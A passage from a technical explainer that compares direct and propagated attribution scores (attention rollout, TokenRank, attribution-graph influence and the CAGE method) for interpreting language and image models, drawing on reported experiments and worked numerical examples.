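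The single jumps are therefore informative about these prompts, but the tasks also make them likely. In every task, the model only has to copy a letter or word that already appears in the prompt, and we would expect a direct edge to be enough for copying. The finding also concerns only the token that holds the answer. In a two-hop lookup, the first record may well influence the answer through the second, but the route from the answer letter doesn't show whether it does.

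### Could a better all-route score work?

Jin and colleagues tested the standard form of rollout, with an even split between attention and residual. Herasimchyk and colleagues found that this split is badly wrong in trained models. They estimate attention's share at each layer from the lengths of the vectors involved:

λ = (length after the layer's attention + length of the attention output − length before) / (2 × length after)

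Suppose the residual stream has length 10 and attention adds a vector of length 1 at a right angle to it. The new length is about 10.05 and attention's share is about 0.05, a tenth of the 0.5 used in standard rollout. If all 28 layers had this share and the same attention matrix, the average number of hops would fall from 14 to about 1.5. One-hop walks would then have the largest weight, as they do in Katz centrality.

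Herasimchyk and colleagues compared three versions of rollout with the measured influence of each position in ten models with 3 to 176 billion parameters, using three text collections. They defined error as the average distance the predicted influence would have to move to match the measured influence, as a fraction of the text's length. The error was 0.62 for attention alone, 0.60 with the even split and 0.09 with the estimated shares.

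The measurements came from gradients, but setting token embeddings to zero gave similar results. On longer texts of 2,048 tokens, the estimated shares still did best for every model, although the even split was almost as good for two of the ten. In all 24 comparisons, the corrected rollout also predicted the direction in which influence would shift when the attention outputs were strengthened or weakened by 20%.

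Their theory explains why the even split fails in deep models. Causal masking moves influence towards early tokens, while residual connections and most position encodings move it back towards recent ones. If the sum of the attention shares grows without limit as layers are added, as it does for any fixed share such as an even split, all the influence ends up on the first token. Later tokens keep some influence if the sum stays finite.

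This doesn't contradict the results of Jin and colleagues, because the two studies test scores for different purposes. A profile averaged over a thousand texts shows how much a position usually matters, whereas an explanation has to identify the tokens that matter in one prompt. For half of the ten models, Herasimchyk and colleagues removed all information about the text from the attention weights and still predicted the average profile well. A score computed from such weights can't distinguish an answer word from a filler word in the same position.

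Rollout with estimated shares, applied to each prompt's real attention weights, might still predict replacement effects much better than the standard version, but neither study tried it. When the shares are small, the product is close to a weighted sum of the layers' direct attention plus a term for the answer's own position. The correction would therefore remove much of the position bias by making rollout more like a direct-edge score. The plain average of direct attention, which is one such score, was not among the better scores in the replacement tests.

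According to Jin and colleagues, Metzger and colleagues proposed a correction to flow in 2022, normalising it so that it no longer depends on position in models with a causal mask. The replacement tests didn't include that version, nor any flow that takes the model's particular answer into account. But in the instruction-tuned 1.7B model, flow is a running total of the last layer's attention row, so rescaling it by position can recover at most what that row contains. The model reads the answer mainly at layer 20, eight layers before the last.

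The study has other limits, most of which Jin and colleagues acknowledge. No prompt was longer than 307 tokens, 448 of the 576 were synthetic, every answer was a single token, and the largest model had 4 billion parameters. The most important gap for propagated scores is that there were only 34 two-hop prompts, all from two Qwen3 models. These prompts placed the relevant records just before the question, so closeness to the answer alone reached a correlation of 0.50, and a score that favours early tokens was bound to do badly. A fairer test would scatter both records through the prompt and check whether the first record's best route passes through the second.

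## What does iterating a single attention matrix show?

Attention rollout multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers. Erel and colleagues instead multiply one matrix by itself. They tested this on image models, which have no causal mask and whose tokens are mostly small patches of a picture.

They treat the matrix as a Markov chain, in which a walker on token i moves to token j with probability A[i,j]. Direct-edge scores then describe a single step. Row i gives the probability that a walker starting at token i is on each token after one step. If the walker starts at a uniformly random token, these probabilities are the column sums divided by the number of tokens.

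Multiplying by A again gives the probabilities after two steps, which include indirect attention. These probabilities come only from two-hop walks, so a strong direct edge counts only as part of a longer walk. Katz centrality instead adds up walks of every length.

If the walker keeps going, the probabilities usually settle into a steady state that doesn't depend on the starting point. Erel and colleagues call this steady state TokenRank. Random restarts guarantee that there is only one steady state, and with them TokenRank ranks tokens in the same order as Katz centrality.

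### An example where the leader changes

Erel and colleagues illustrate the difference with five tokens. Several tokens attend mainly to token 0, which attends mainly to token 3, which attends mainly to token 4. These invented weights follow the same pattern:

| | to 0 | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Token 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
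| Token 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Token 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Token 4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |

A walker who starts at a random token has these probabilities:

| | Token 0 | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step (column sum ÷ 5) | **0.44** | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Two steps | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.03 | **0.42** | 0.29 |
| Steady state, no restarts | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.28 | **0.36** |

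Token 0 has the largest column sum, but much of it comes from tokens 1 and 2, which receive little attention themselves. Token 4 gets most of its attention from token 3, which receives far more. The steady state weights attention by the score of the token it comes from, so token 4 ranks first. After two steps, token 3 ranks first, so the number of steps affects the ranking, as α does in Katz centrality.

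The starting point also matters when the walk is short. A walk that starts at token 4 has a 54% chance of being at token 3 after two steps, compared with 42% for a walk that starts at a random token.

### Metastable groups and the second eigenvalue

Image patches that show the same thing tend to attend to each other. Erel and colleagues call a group of such patches metastable, because a random walk that enters the group tends to stay there for a long time.

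Suppose an image has a group of cat patches and a group of background patches, and the walker crosses from one group to the other with probability 0.05 per step. If p is the probability of being in the cat group, the next step changes it to

0.95p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.05 + 0.9p

The steady state is p = 0.5, and each step multiplies the distance from it by 0.9. A walker that starts on a cat patch is still in the cat group after two steps with probability 0.905. By then, its position within the group may depend little on which patch it started from. A few steps can therefore even out the scores inside each group while keeping the contrast between groups, but too many erase that contrast.

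The factor 0.9 is λ₂, the second-largest eigenvalue of the matrix; the largest is always 1. In one head of the image model DINOv1, λ₂ was 0.44 for a photograph and 0.16 for an image of random pixels. After two steps, the slowest-fading pattern keeps about 19% of its strength for the photograph and 3% for the random pixels.

Random matrices have a very small λ₂, so Erel and colleagues guessed that heads with a large λ₂ carry more information, and they weight each head by its λ₂ when averaging the heads. The benefits were small. In their segmentation test, the weighting raised the main score from 94.28 to 94.29. When they trained classifiers to recognise objects from TokenRank maps, the weighting gave the same accuracy as a plain average of the heads for CLIP, and raised accuracy by 0.05 points for DINOv1 and 0.7 points for DINOv2.

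A large λ₂ may also have a less useful cause: outlier tokens, which have unusually large activations and attract a lot of attention. *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that layers with a large λ₂ are often those where outlier tokens appear. These tokens are often in visually uninformative parts of the image, although they seem to store information about the image as a whole.

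### Four tests on images

The segmentation task was to mark which pixels belong to a named object in 4,276 images from 445 categories. Erel and colleagues added noise to each image, used the image generator FLUX-Schnell to remove it, and recorded the attention between image patches and the word for the object. They could start from the word's row, which shows the patches the word draws on, or from its column, which shows the patches that draw on the word. The comparison method, Concept Attention, was the previous best on this benchmark and used the same generator.

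| Method | Pixel accuracy | mIoU | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row, one step | 73.96 | 54.65 | 82.64 |
| Row, two steps | 83.73 | 69.58 | 93.68 |
| Row, three steps | 82.93 | 68.81 | 94.01 |
| Column, one step | 80.55 | 64.02 | 87.20 |
| Column, two steps | 84.12 | 70.20 | 94.29 |
| Column, three steps | 79.25 | 63.32 | 89.80 |
| Concept Attention | 83.07 | 71.04 | 90.45 |

The second step helped a lot from either starting point. Taking two steps from the column clearly beat Concept Attention on mAP, which doesn't depend on a cutoff between object and background, but did slightly worse on mIoU, which measures how well the marked region overlaps the true one. A third step from the column undid much of the gain. Erel and colleagues explain that these walks end up at hubs, which are usually background.

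Erel and colleagues took the one-step rows from the earlier method's implementation, so the gain from one step to two may partly come from other differences in setup.

**Linear probes.** Erel and colleagues next trained simple classifiers to recognise which of ten kinds of object an image showed, using only attention maps from all layers and heads. The table gives their accuracy in percent:

| Map | DINOv1 | DINOv2 | CLIP |
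|---|---|---|---|
| Column sum | 75.52 | 91.34 | 75.80 |
| TokenRank | 77.50 | 93.27 | 76.13 |
| Row of the summary token | 79.92 | 95.11 | 74.90 |

TokenRank beat the column sum by 0.3 to 2 points. But these models have a special token that summarises the whole image, and its attention row did better than TokenRank in both DINO models. When we know which token the model uses for its answer, a direct-edge score from that token can be better.

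**Masking.** This test is the closest to the ablations described earlier. On 5,000 images, Erel and colleagues blocked all attention to the highest-ranked tokens in each head, a few more at a time, and measured how quickly classification accuracy fell. They masked only the first half of the layers and never masked the special tokens. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve as a fraction of the original accuracy, so lower is better:

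| Ranking | ViT | CLIP | DINOv1 | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Column sum | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| Attention to the central patch | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| TokenRank | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.64 |

TokenRank did best in every family of models, but it beat the best direct score by more than 0.01 only in DINOv2. In CLIP and DINOv1, the best direct score was how much each patch attends to the centre of the image. That score probably works because photographs tend to have their subject in the middle.

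**Image generation.** An existing method for guiding an image generator uses column sums to find the important regions. Replacing them with TokenRank improved FID (a measure of distance from real images) from 52.48 to 50.14. Without guidance, the generator had an even better FID of 45.77 but did worse on another measure of quality.

### Does the model ever take the second step?

The main objection to this method is that a head applies its attention matrix only once in each forward pass, so information doesn't follow two-step walks on that matrix. The model makes its second hop in the next layer, and rollout uses that layer's matrix to account for it. Erel and colleagues accept that attention implements only direct influence between tokens.

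The best reply is that the extra steps remove noise from the attention map. Suppose three cat patches have direct scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 for the word "cat", and the second patch attends equally to all three. If we replace its score with the average of the scores it attends to, it rises from 0.2 to 0.63. A background patch that scored 0.6 by accident, but attends to other background patches with scores of 0.1, falls to 0.1. (Starting from the column, the method of Erel and colleagues takes weighted sums instead of averages, but the idea is the same.)

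This is a claim about usefulness, and the segmentation results support it. They measure how well the map matches the true outline of the object, but they don't show whether the model used those patches in the way the walk suggests. Another way of smoothing the map, such as averaging over patches with similar colours, might work just as well.

The masking results are harder to explain by noise removal alone. Blocking a token removes an amount of attention equal to its column sum, but TokenRank predicted the damage slightly better than the column sum did. Perhaps attention from tokens that many others attend to matters more because later layers pass their content on. If neighbouring layers have similar attention patterns, a second step on one matrix would approximate the next layer's step. Erel and colleagues didn't include the product of the layers' actual matrices in this test, so we can't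 tell whether the approximation improves the prediction.

### What carries over to language models?

Most of this doesn't carry over directly to models with a causal mask. Without restarts, TokenRank gives the whole score to the first token. Metastable groups need tokens that attend to each other, which the mask prevents.

The second eigenvalue also loses its meaning. The eigenvalues of a causal matrix are its diagonal entries, so λ₂ is the largest weight that any token after the first places on itself. A head that spreads its attention evenly over all visible tokens has diagonal entries of 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, which makes its λ₂ 0.5. This is higher than the 0.44 for the photograph, even though the head has no groups. Without a mask, evenly spread attention has a λ₂ of 0.

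Conversely, λ₂ weighting can give useful heads too little weight. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (Li, 2026) examines a head in GPT-2 that almost always attends to the previous token. Apart from the eigenvalue of 1 that every attention matrix has, its eigenvalues are close to zero, so λ₂ weighting would nearly remove the head from the average.

Li also tested whether eigenvalues predict how long differences between tokens survive when the layers' average attention matrices are multiplied together, leaving out residual connections. For GPT-2's 12 layers, the eigenvalues predicted that about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ would remain, but the measured value was 5 × 10⁻⁴, tens of millions of times larger. None of the summaries of a single head's matrix tested in GPT-2, Pythia-410m and Llama-3-8B, including eigenvalues, the spread of attention and the share that goes to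 the first token, predicted which heads mattered when ablated.

We can recover groups by ignoring the direction of attention. *Geometry of Reason* averages each attention matrix with its transpose, then computes the second eigenvalue of a related matrix, the graph Laplacian. But the resulting graph no longer shows which token attends to which, and we need that to explain an answer. It is more natural to try the original method on diffusion language models, since they have no causal mask.

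A few steps with restarts can still be useful under a causal mask. Kim and Park tested this on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, using essays by Paul Graham. They compared one token's attention row with a PageRank score that started from the same row and spread through the attention matrix of the preceding tokens. The PageRank score better predicted which of those tokens would receive attention later. Deleting tokens by this score also changed the model's next-token probabilities less than deleting them by the attention row.

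However, the direct score used the attention of one token, while PageRank also used that of all the tokens in the window. Part of the gain may therefore come from including more tokens' attention, which doesn't require a second hop. Summing each column of the attention matrix over the same window would have been a fairer comparison.

Kim and Park's tests of their full memory-saving method on Qwen3-8B give less support to propagation. With three quarters of the cache deleted, PageRank alone scored 37.4 on the long-text tasks, while SnapKV, an existing method based on direct attention from recent tokens, scored 41.9. Value-vector lengths alone scored 44.7, and combining them with PageRank raised this to 46.3. PageRank added some information but was a poor guide on its own. The comparison with SnapKV isn't a clean test of propagation, because this version of PageRank covers only recent tokens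 and a sample of earlier ones. A version that covers the whole cache, by linking tokens that receive attention from the same recent tokens, scored 41.9 on its own, the same as SnapKV.

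## Do propagated scores predict the effect of removing a feature?

A second hop in a graph of internal features matches a step that the model takes, because features in later layers take input from features in earlier ones. This isn't true of a second hop on a single attention matrix. Ameisen and colleagues used feature graphs in one of the few tests that compare direct and propagated scores. They switched off features one at a time on 20 prompts and found that propagated influence predicted the change in the model's output better than the direct edge to the output did.

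### What an edge between features contains

A network called a cross-layer transcoder replaces the model's feed-forward blocks. Each feature reads a token's vector at one layer and can write to the output of that layer and every later one. Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the largest transcoder for the research model replaced all the feed-forward blocks, the most likely next token stayed the same on about half of the test prompts. In the graph of a single prompt, error nodes make up for what the transcoder misses.

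The edge from feature s to feature t has weight a × w, where a is the activation of s and w is how much the input to t rises per unit of that activation. Because attention patterns and normalisation stay fixed, the weights of the edges into a feature add up to its total input.

The factor w already sums over every route from s to t through attention heads and residual connections, so a "direct" edge here can include several moves between tokens. Propagation adds only the influence that passes through other features.

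Most of a feature's effect can pass through other features. Given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the research model completes the acronym with "DAG". Features for the word "Analytics" contribute mainly by activating later features that Ameisen and colleagues label "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG".

### From edges to influence

Ameisen and colleagues use a propagated score to decide which nodes to keep when they prune a graph:

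1. Replace each edge weight with its absolute value.
2. Divide the weights into each node by their sum, so that each row of A sums to 1. Input tokens and error nodes have empty rows because nothing feeds into them.
3. Compute B = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.
4. Take the rows of B for the candidate output tokens and average them, weighting each row by the probability of its token. This gives every node one influence score.
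5. Keep the highest-scoring nodes that together hold about 80% of the total score.

B is the walk-sum matrix with α = 1, and the sum is finite because the graph is acyclic. The score is therefore an undamped Katz score in which the base amount is the token's probability for each output token and zero for every other node.

We can also read a node's influence as the chance that a random walker passes through that node. The walker starts at an output token, picked according to its probability, and moves back to a source with probability equal to the scaled edge weight.

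For an invented example, suppose output o has incoming weights of 3 from feature f, 1 from input token p2 and −1 from an error node. Feature f has incoming weights of 6 from input token p1 and −2 from p2. With o as the only output, and a base of 1:

| Node | Direct edge to o, scaled | Influence on o | Running share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0.6 | 0.6 | 38% |
| p1 | 0 | 0.45 | 66% |
| p2 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 88% |
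| error node | 0.2 | 0.2 | 100% |

The direct score ranks p1 last, although more walks end there than at any other node. Keeping the smallest group of nodes that holds 80% of the influence removes only the error node.

The total here is 1.6 because influence that passes through f counts at f and again at p1 or p2. Keeping 80% of this total therefore does not mean explaining 80% of the output.

The algorithm filters edges in a similar way. It rescales the rows of the smaller graph, then scores each edge by its scaled weight times the influence of the node it feeds. Output tokens have no influence on themselves in B, so the algorithm uses their probability as their score. It keeps the edges that account for about 98% of the total score. In the example, removing the error node raises the scaled weight of the edge from f to o from 0.6 to 0.75, and the edge from p1 to f scores 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56.

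The method's printed pseudocode has an orientation error. It stores the weight from i to j in row j, as A does here, but then multiplies B by the list of output probabilities. Output tokens have no outgoing edges, so their columns in B contain only zeros, and so does the product. The correct product uses the transpose of B, which matches the weighted average of rows that Ameisen and colleagues describe in their main text. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) builds similar graphs for image generators but indexes the matrix by source and then target, so the scores are in a column.

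With the default thresholds, pruning typically cuts the number of nodes about 10-fold and the number of edges about 500-fold. Much of the second reduction follows from the first: if edges were evenly spread, keeping a tenth of the nodes would keep only a hundredth of the edges. Ameisen and colleagues show what different node thresholds do to the graph for another acronym:

| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
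|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness is the share of the nodes' input that comes from nodes still in the graph and not from errors, with more weight on influential nodes. Going from 95% to 80% removes three quarters of the nodes and lowers completeness by 0.17.

Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds of 80% and 98% arbitrary, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses the same values, as do Mazur and colleagues. For the image generator, these thresholds reduced the number of nodes only 2.4-fold and edges about 10-fold, partly because Mazur and colleagues never prune error nodes and had already limited the graph's size while building it.

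### The ablation tests

On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in turn and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved, using KL divergence. They then correlated the logarithm of this change with the logarithms of three predictors. Influence on the output correlated most strongly, followed by the direct edge to the output and then the feature's activation. They plot the correlations without printing the values, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the gaps.

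In a second test, also on 20 prompts, they measured how each ablation changed the activations of later features. The influence of one feature on another had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the relative change in the second feature's activation. They give no correlation for the direct edge alone, so this result shows that influence is informative but not that propagation helps.

How they switch off a feature affects both results. They compute the feed-forward outputs without the feature over a chosen range of layers, then hold those outputs fixed. If a feature writes to many layers, subtracting it separately at each one could count its effect twice, because a change at layer 2 may already cause part of the change at layer 3. Holding the outputs fixed avoids this, but it also prevents other features from responding until after the chosen range.

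Attention patterns also stay fixed, so a direct effect between two features is nearly guaranteed to match its edge. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the informative part of such a test is the knock-on effect, where feature A changes feature B and B then changes C. Their second test used a range that ended two layers after the ablated feature's layer. For targets close to that feature, the test nearly repeats the arithmetic that produced the edge, and some of the 0.72 must come from these targets.

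The first test is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because its design favours the direct score. A feature's direct effect on the output is nearly guaranteed, and holding a range of layers fixed blocks some of the indirect routes. If the range covered every layer, only direct effects would remain. Influence still predicted the effect of removing a feature better than the direct score did, which suggests that indirect routes carry real effects.

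Neither test measures the sign of an effect. KL divergence is never negative, and the second test takes the absolute value of the change. For example, when the model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", basketball features raise the output "basketball" and lower "football". An unsigned score can predict that these features matter but not whether they raise or lower a given output, and neither test penalizes it for this.

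### A test with attention free to respond

Mazur and colleagues ran a stricter version of the feature-to-feature test on the image generator FLUX.1[schnell]. In each of 86 graphs, they took the 30 features with the most influence on other features, removed each one at a single position in the original model, and recomputed everything downstream, including attention. They then compared the size of the change in each of the other 29 features with the matching entry of B.

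The mean Spearman correlation was 0.68 for graphs that explain a feature of the image and 0.55 for those that explain a feature of the text prompt. Correlations for individual graphs ranged from 0.32 to 0.90. On two other image generators, the median correlations were 0.64 and 0.57. The graphs came from the case studies in the same paper, so they aren't a random sample, although the feature pairs within each graph were chosen automatically.

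These correlations are encouraging because ranking only the 30 strongest features is harder than separating strong features from the many that hardly matter. However, pairs with similar predicted influence could differ in their real effect by a factor of ten or more. B is therefore better for identifying a group of important features than for ranking them. Mazur and colleagues, too, report no result for direct edges, so the 20-prompt output test is the only comparison of the two kinds of score on these graphs.

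Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), who present *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for building these graphs, note that ablation needs about one run of the model per feature. But a full graph also needs a backward pass for every feature, so using it to predict the effects saves less computation than one might expect. Unlike ablation, the graph also shows the routes by which each feature influences the output.

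Propagated influence saves more computation when it is used to build the graph. Mazur and colleagues start from the target and repeatedly expand the 50 features that seem to have the most influence on it, based on the part of the graph built so far. They stop after 1,000 backward passes, which takes about 40 minutes per graph. On 30 targets, raising the limit from 500 to 1,500 passes improved the correlation with ablation only from 0.66 to 0.69.

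### Should long routes count in full?

The undamped sum has a practical advantage here because the number of hops in a feature graph depends partly on the transcoder. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders, which write to only one layer, produced a seven-hop chain of Copenhagen features only. The cross-layer version collapsed the chain into features at layer 1. Damping would penalise the longer chain, as it would sentences split into smaller nodes, even though both graphs describe the same model on the same prompt. With α = 1, a feature that only passes on its input doesn't reduce the influence of the features before it.

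But other evidence supports discounting long routes. Ameisen and colleagues applied the same disturbance to the original model and to the substitute that the graph describes. One layer later, the changes in the two models pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction). The differences then grew substantially from layer to layer, especially in the size of the changes. An effect traced across many layers is therefore less trustworthy than one traced across two. None of the three predictors in the output test was a damped sum, so we don't know whether an α slightly below 1 would have done better.

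Many routes stop at error nodes before they reach the prompt. Nobody can interpret these nodes or trace influence back past them. A random walk back through the graph ends at either an input token or an error node, and Ameisen and colleagues call the share that ends at input tokens the replacement score. On one example prompt, the score was 0.61 with the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with ordinary transcoders, so even in the better graph, 39% of the influence came from error nodes. On a request for malware written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the model's refusal.

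The individual case studies have a similar weakness. To change the model's answer, Ameisen and colleagues often had to set a feature to a negative multiple of its original value instead of zero, and they typically chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. These experiments are therefore much better evidence for the direction of an effect in the graph than for its size.

### When the answer depends on where the model looks

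Frozen attention causes the most serious omissions. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The feature graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word. In a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options, but it leaves out how the model identified 1945 as correct. No propagated score can recover these influences, because they aren't in any of the edges.

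Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to explain attention itself. Before softmax, a head's attention score depends on the product of a query vector from the token that attends and a key vector from the token it attends to. If each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum of terms, one for each pair of a query feature and a key feature. For the multiple-choice question, the important terms involved "correct answer" features on the key side. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed these features on option B and added them to another option, the model's answer changed.

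Their most telling example is a yes-or-no question about whether a banana is yellow. The model answers "Yes", or "No" if the question says red instead. In both cases, the features behind the answer receive strong input from the word "banana", and the differences between those inputs don't explain the different answers. But the information comes through different attention heads, with one set attending to "banana" when the colour fits and another when it doesn't. Strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one, only where these heads form their queries, was enough to change "Yes" to "No". A sum over the original edges would credit "banana" in both cases and miss much of the colour's effect.

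These new terms don't fit easily into a walk-sum, because each depends on two features and disappears if either is missing, while an edge has only one source. Kamath and colleagues therefore list the pairs alongside the graph and record how much each head contributes to each edge. To make this manageable, they place features at every layer so that an edge crosses only one layer of attention, but this means edges through feed-forward blocks are no longer exactly linear.

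Their experiments also show why freezing attention can distort an ablation test. In the "Aunt Sally" example, they had to alter 3–10% of the heads to stop the model from repeating the name. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, altering fewer than half as many was enough. They suspect that some heads start attending to "Sally" when others stop. Freezing attention prevents this compensation and can make a feature look more necessary than it is.

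A later extension gives attention its own nodes. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and graphs, now offers such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, using a method from the research group OpenMOSS. Ablation tests on these graphs could show whether adding attention makes propagated influence more accurate.

### What others have done with the graphs

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the public release of *circuit-tracer* in May 2025. Hanna and colleagues report that it handles models of up to 14 billion parameters. It attributes from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if fewer cover 95% of the probability. Its package page, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, lists the familiar thresholds of 0.8 and 0.98 as defaults and a cap of 7,500 features per graph.

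A review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues gives an example from Gemma-2-2B with both a direct and an indirect route. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activates "Texas" features and then "say Austin" features, but other paths go straight from Dallas to Austin. A direct score would count only the direct route, while influence adds the two together. Neither score shows how much each route contributed, so we have to look at the paths themselves to find out.

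Lindsey and colleagues also studied how best to combine pruning with transcoders that activate fewer features. For a given final graph size, moderate pruning worked better than none or a lot. They recommend training a transcoder with 5–10 times as many active features as the final graph should contain, then pruning the rest. But they judged the graphs by replacement score, which is computed from the same influence matrix as the pruning. The recommendation would be stronger if ablations supported it.

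Other researchers study the shape of the graph. Network-motif analysis, a technique from biology, counts small wiring patterns and compares them with those in randomly rewired graphs. When researchers applied it to feature graphs in 2026, they found that the Dallas pattern, in which one node affects another both directly and through a third, is much more common than chance would predict. This is a reason to consider indirect routes, although counting patterns doesn't measure how much influence they carry. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) looks for structural signs of faulty steps in a model's written reasoning.

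In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied questions that a model must answer by combining several retrieved passages. They merged the features at each token into one node, then compared the graphs for 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers from Llama-3-8B on each of three datasets. The graphs for correct answers had longer maximum paths and a lower maximum PageRank, meaning influence was less concentrated on a single token. Graph size could explain some of this difference, because a larger graph has room for longer paths and its PageRank scores, which sum to 1, are spread over more nodes, which tends to lower the maximum.

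Guo and colleagues then trained a classifier on the graphs to predict whether an answer was correct. On 500 test answers per dataset, it was on average 11.5% more accurate than asking the model to judge its own answer. The classifier used PageRank along with node types, edge counts, edge weights and other statistics, so we can't tell from this result whether propagated scores added anything to the direct ones.

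They also found that incorrect answers relied less on processing within the question and more on links from the question to text that matched the retrieved documents. So in the early layers, they strengthened attention within the question and weakened attention to the documents. In later layers, they strengthened the link between the question and the generated text. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6% on 667 questions with a mixture of relevant and irrelevant passages, or about 34 more correct answers. They had found the pattern in the same dataset, so the gain on new questions could be smaller. The gain also came from changing attention, which these graphs treat as fixed.

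## What do direct scores miss when an answer builds on earlier generated text?

A feature graph explains a single next-token prediction. When a model writes several sentences before it answers, a prompt sentence can also influence the answer indirectly by shaping an intermediate step, even if the prompt has little direct influence on the answer.

Suppose a prompt contains "Ana has 3 boxes" (p1), "Each box holds 4 pens" (p2) and "She gives away 5 pens" (p3). The model writes "3 × 4 = 12" (g1), "12 − 5 = 7" (g2) and "The answer is 7" (g3). To write g3, the model only has to copy the 7 from g2. A direct score for g3 will give most of the credit to g2, so we learn little from it about which prompt sentences mattered.

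### How much credit stays in the generated text?

In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured token credit on a task that required Qwen3-8B to follow variable assignments scattered through a long prompt. As the model's written reasoning got longer, the reasoning tokens' share of the answer's credit rose from about 80% to over 90%. The top-scoring 10% of input tokens included 26% of the needed ones when the model answered immediately, but less than 10% when it reasoned first. The pilot used only one prompt, so the figures are illustrative.

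*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a model that answers questions about images. With direct scores, 22% of a generated token's credit went to the token just before it, and 58% went to the 20 tokens before it. The image received only 0.7% of the answer's credit.

These shares are consistent with the direct scores being correct. If the answer copies a number from the line above, that line should get most of the direct credit. But this leaves little credit for the prompt, so if an analyst discards the credit given to generated text and ranks the parts of the prompt by what is left, noise can easily determine the order.

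### Passing the credit back to the prompt

Walker and Ewetz call their method CAGE. A base attribution method fills an attribution table with one row of scores per generated sentence, and CAGE then clips and scales the rows as described earlier. Suppose the raw scores for g2 are −0.2 for p1, 0.5 for p2, 2.0 for p3 and 2.5 for g1. The scaled scores are then 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. With invented scores for the other two rows as well, the scaled table is:

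| | draws on p1 | draws on p2 | draws on p3 | draws on g1 | draws on g2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| g2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| g3 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

CAGE adds empty rows for the prompt sentences to get a square matrix A, and then computes

Y = A(I − A)⁻¹

This equals A + A² + A³ + ..., the walk-sum matrix with α = 1. The row of Y for g3 gives the propagated scores of the three prompt sentences. To explain several output sentences together, CAGE adds their rows.

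As in the four-token example, the prompt scores in each generated sentence's row of Y sum to 1, because generated sentences pass on all the credit they receive and every walk ends in the prompt.

Walker and Ewetz also give a step-by-step formula for the row of an output sentence τ:

a = A[τ,:] + Σ_i A[τ,i] A[i,:]

If A stays fixed during the sum, this formula includes only walks of one or two hops, so it doesn't match the matrix version. In the example, the difference is large:

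| Score for g3 | p1 | p2 | p3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| One and two hops | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| All walks | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 1.00 |

The missing 0.4 comes from the path from g3 through g2 and g1 to the prompt (0.8 × 0.5). To fix the formula, we can either process the sentences in order, using the finished row of Y for each earlier sentence in place of A[i,:], or use the ordered pass described earlier.

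### Does CAGE find the right prompt sentences?

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on two Llama 3 models (3 and 8 billion parameters) and two Qwen 3 models (4 and 8 billion). Their direct baseline, row attribution, used the same scores but ignored links between generated sentences. They repeated the comparison with five base methods:

- Perturbation replaces a sentence with end-of-text tokens and measures the drop in log-probability.
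- Context length probing makes the same replacement but measures the change in the whole next-token distribution.
- ReAGent replaces text with plausible alternatives from another language model.
- Integrated gradients (IG) adds up gradients while the input changes gradually from a blank baseline to the real text.
- Attention × IG multiplies those scores by attention weights.

The three datasets were Math (word problems padded with the distractor "Unrelated sentence."), MorehopQA (questions that need several facts and a further reasoning step) and Facts. In Facts, the prompt contains nine claims and asks for three of them. Walker and Ewetz supplied the list themselves and explained two of its entries, so this dataset doesn't test reasoning that the model generated.

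Here are the results for Qwen 3 8B, with the direct score first and the propagated score second. Higher coverage and a smaller area under the deletion curve are better.

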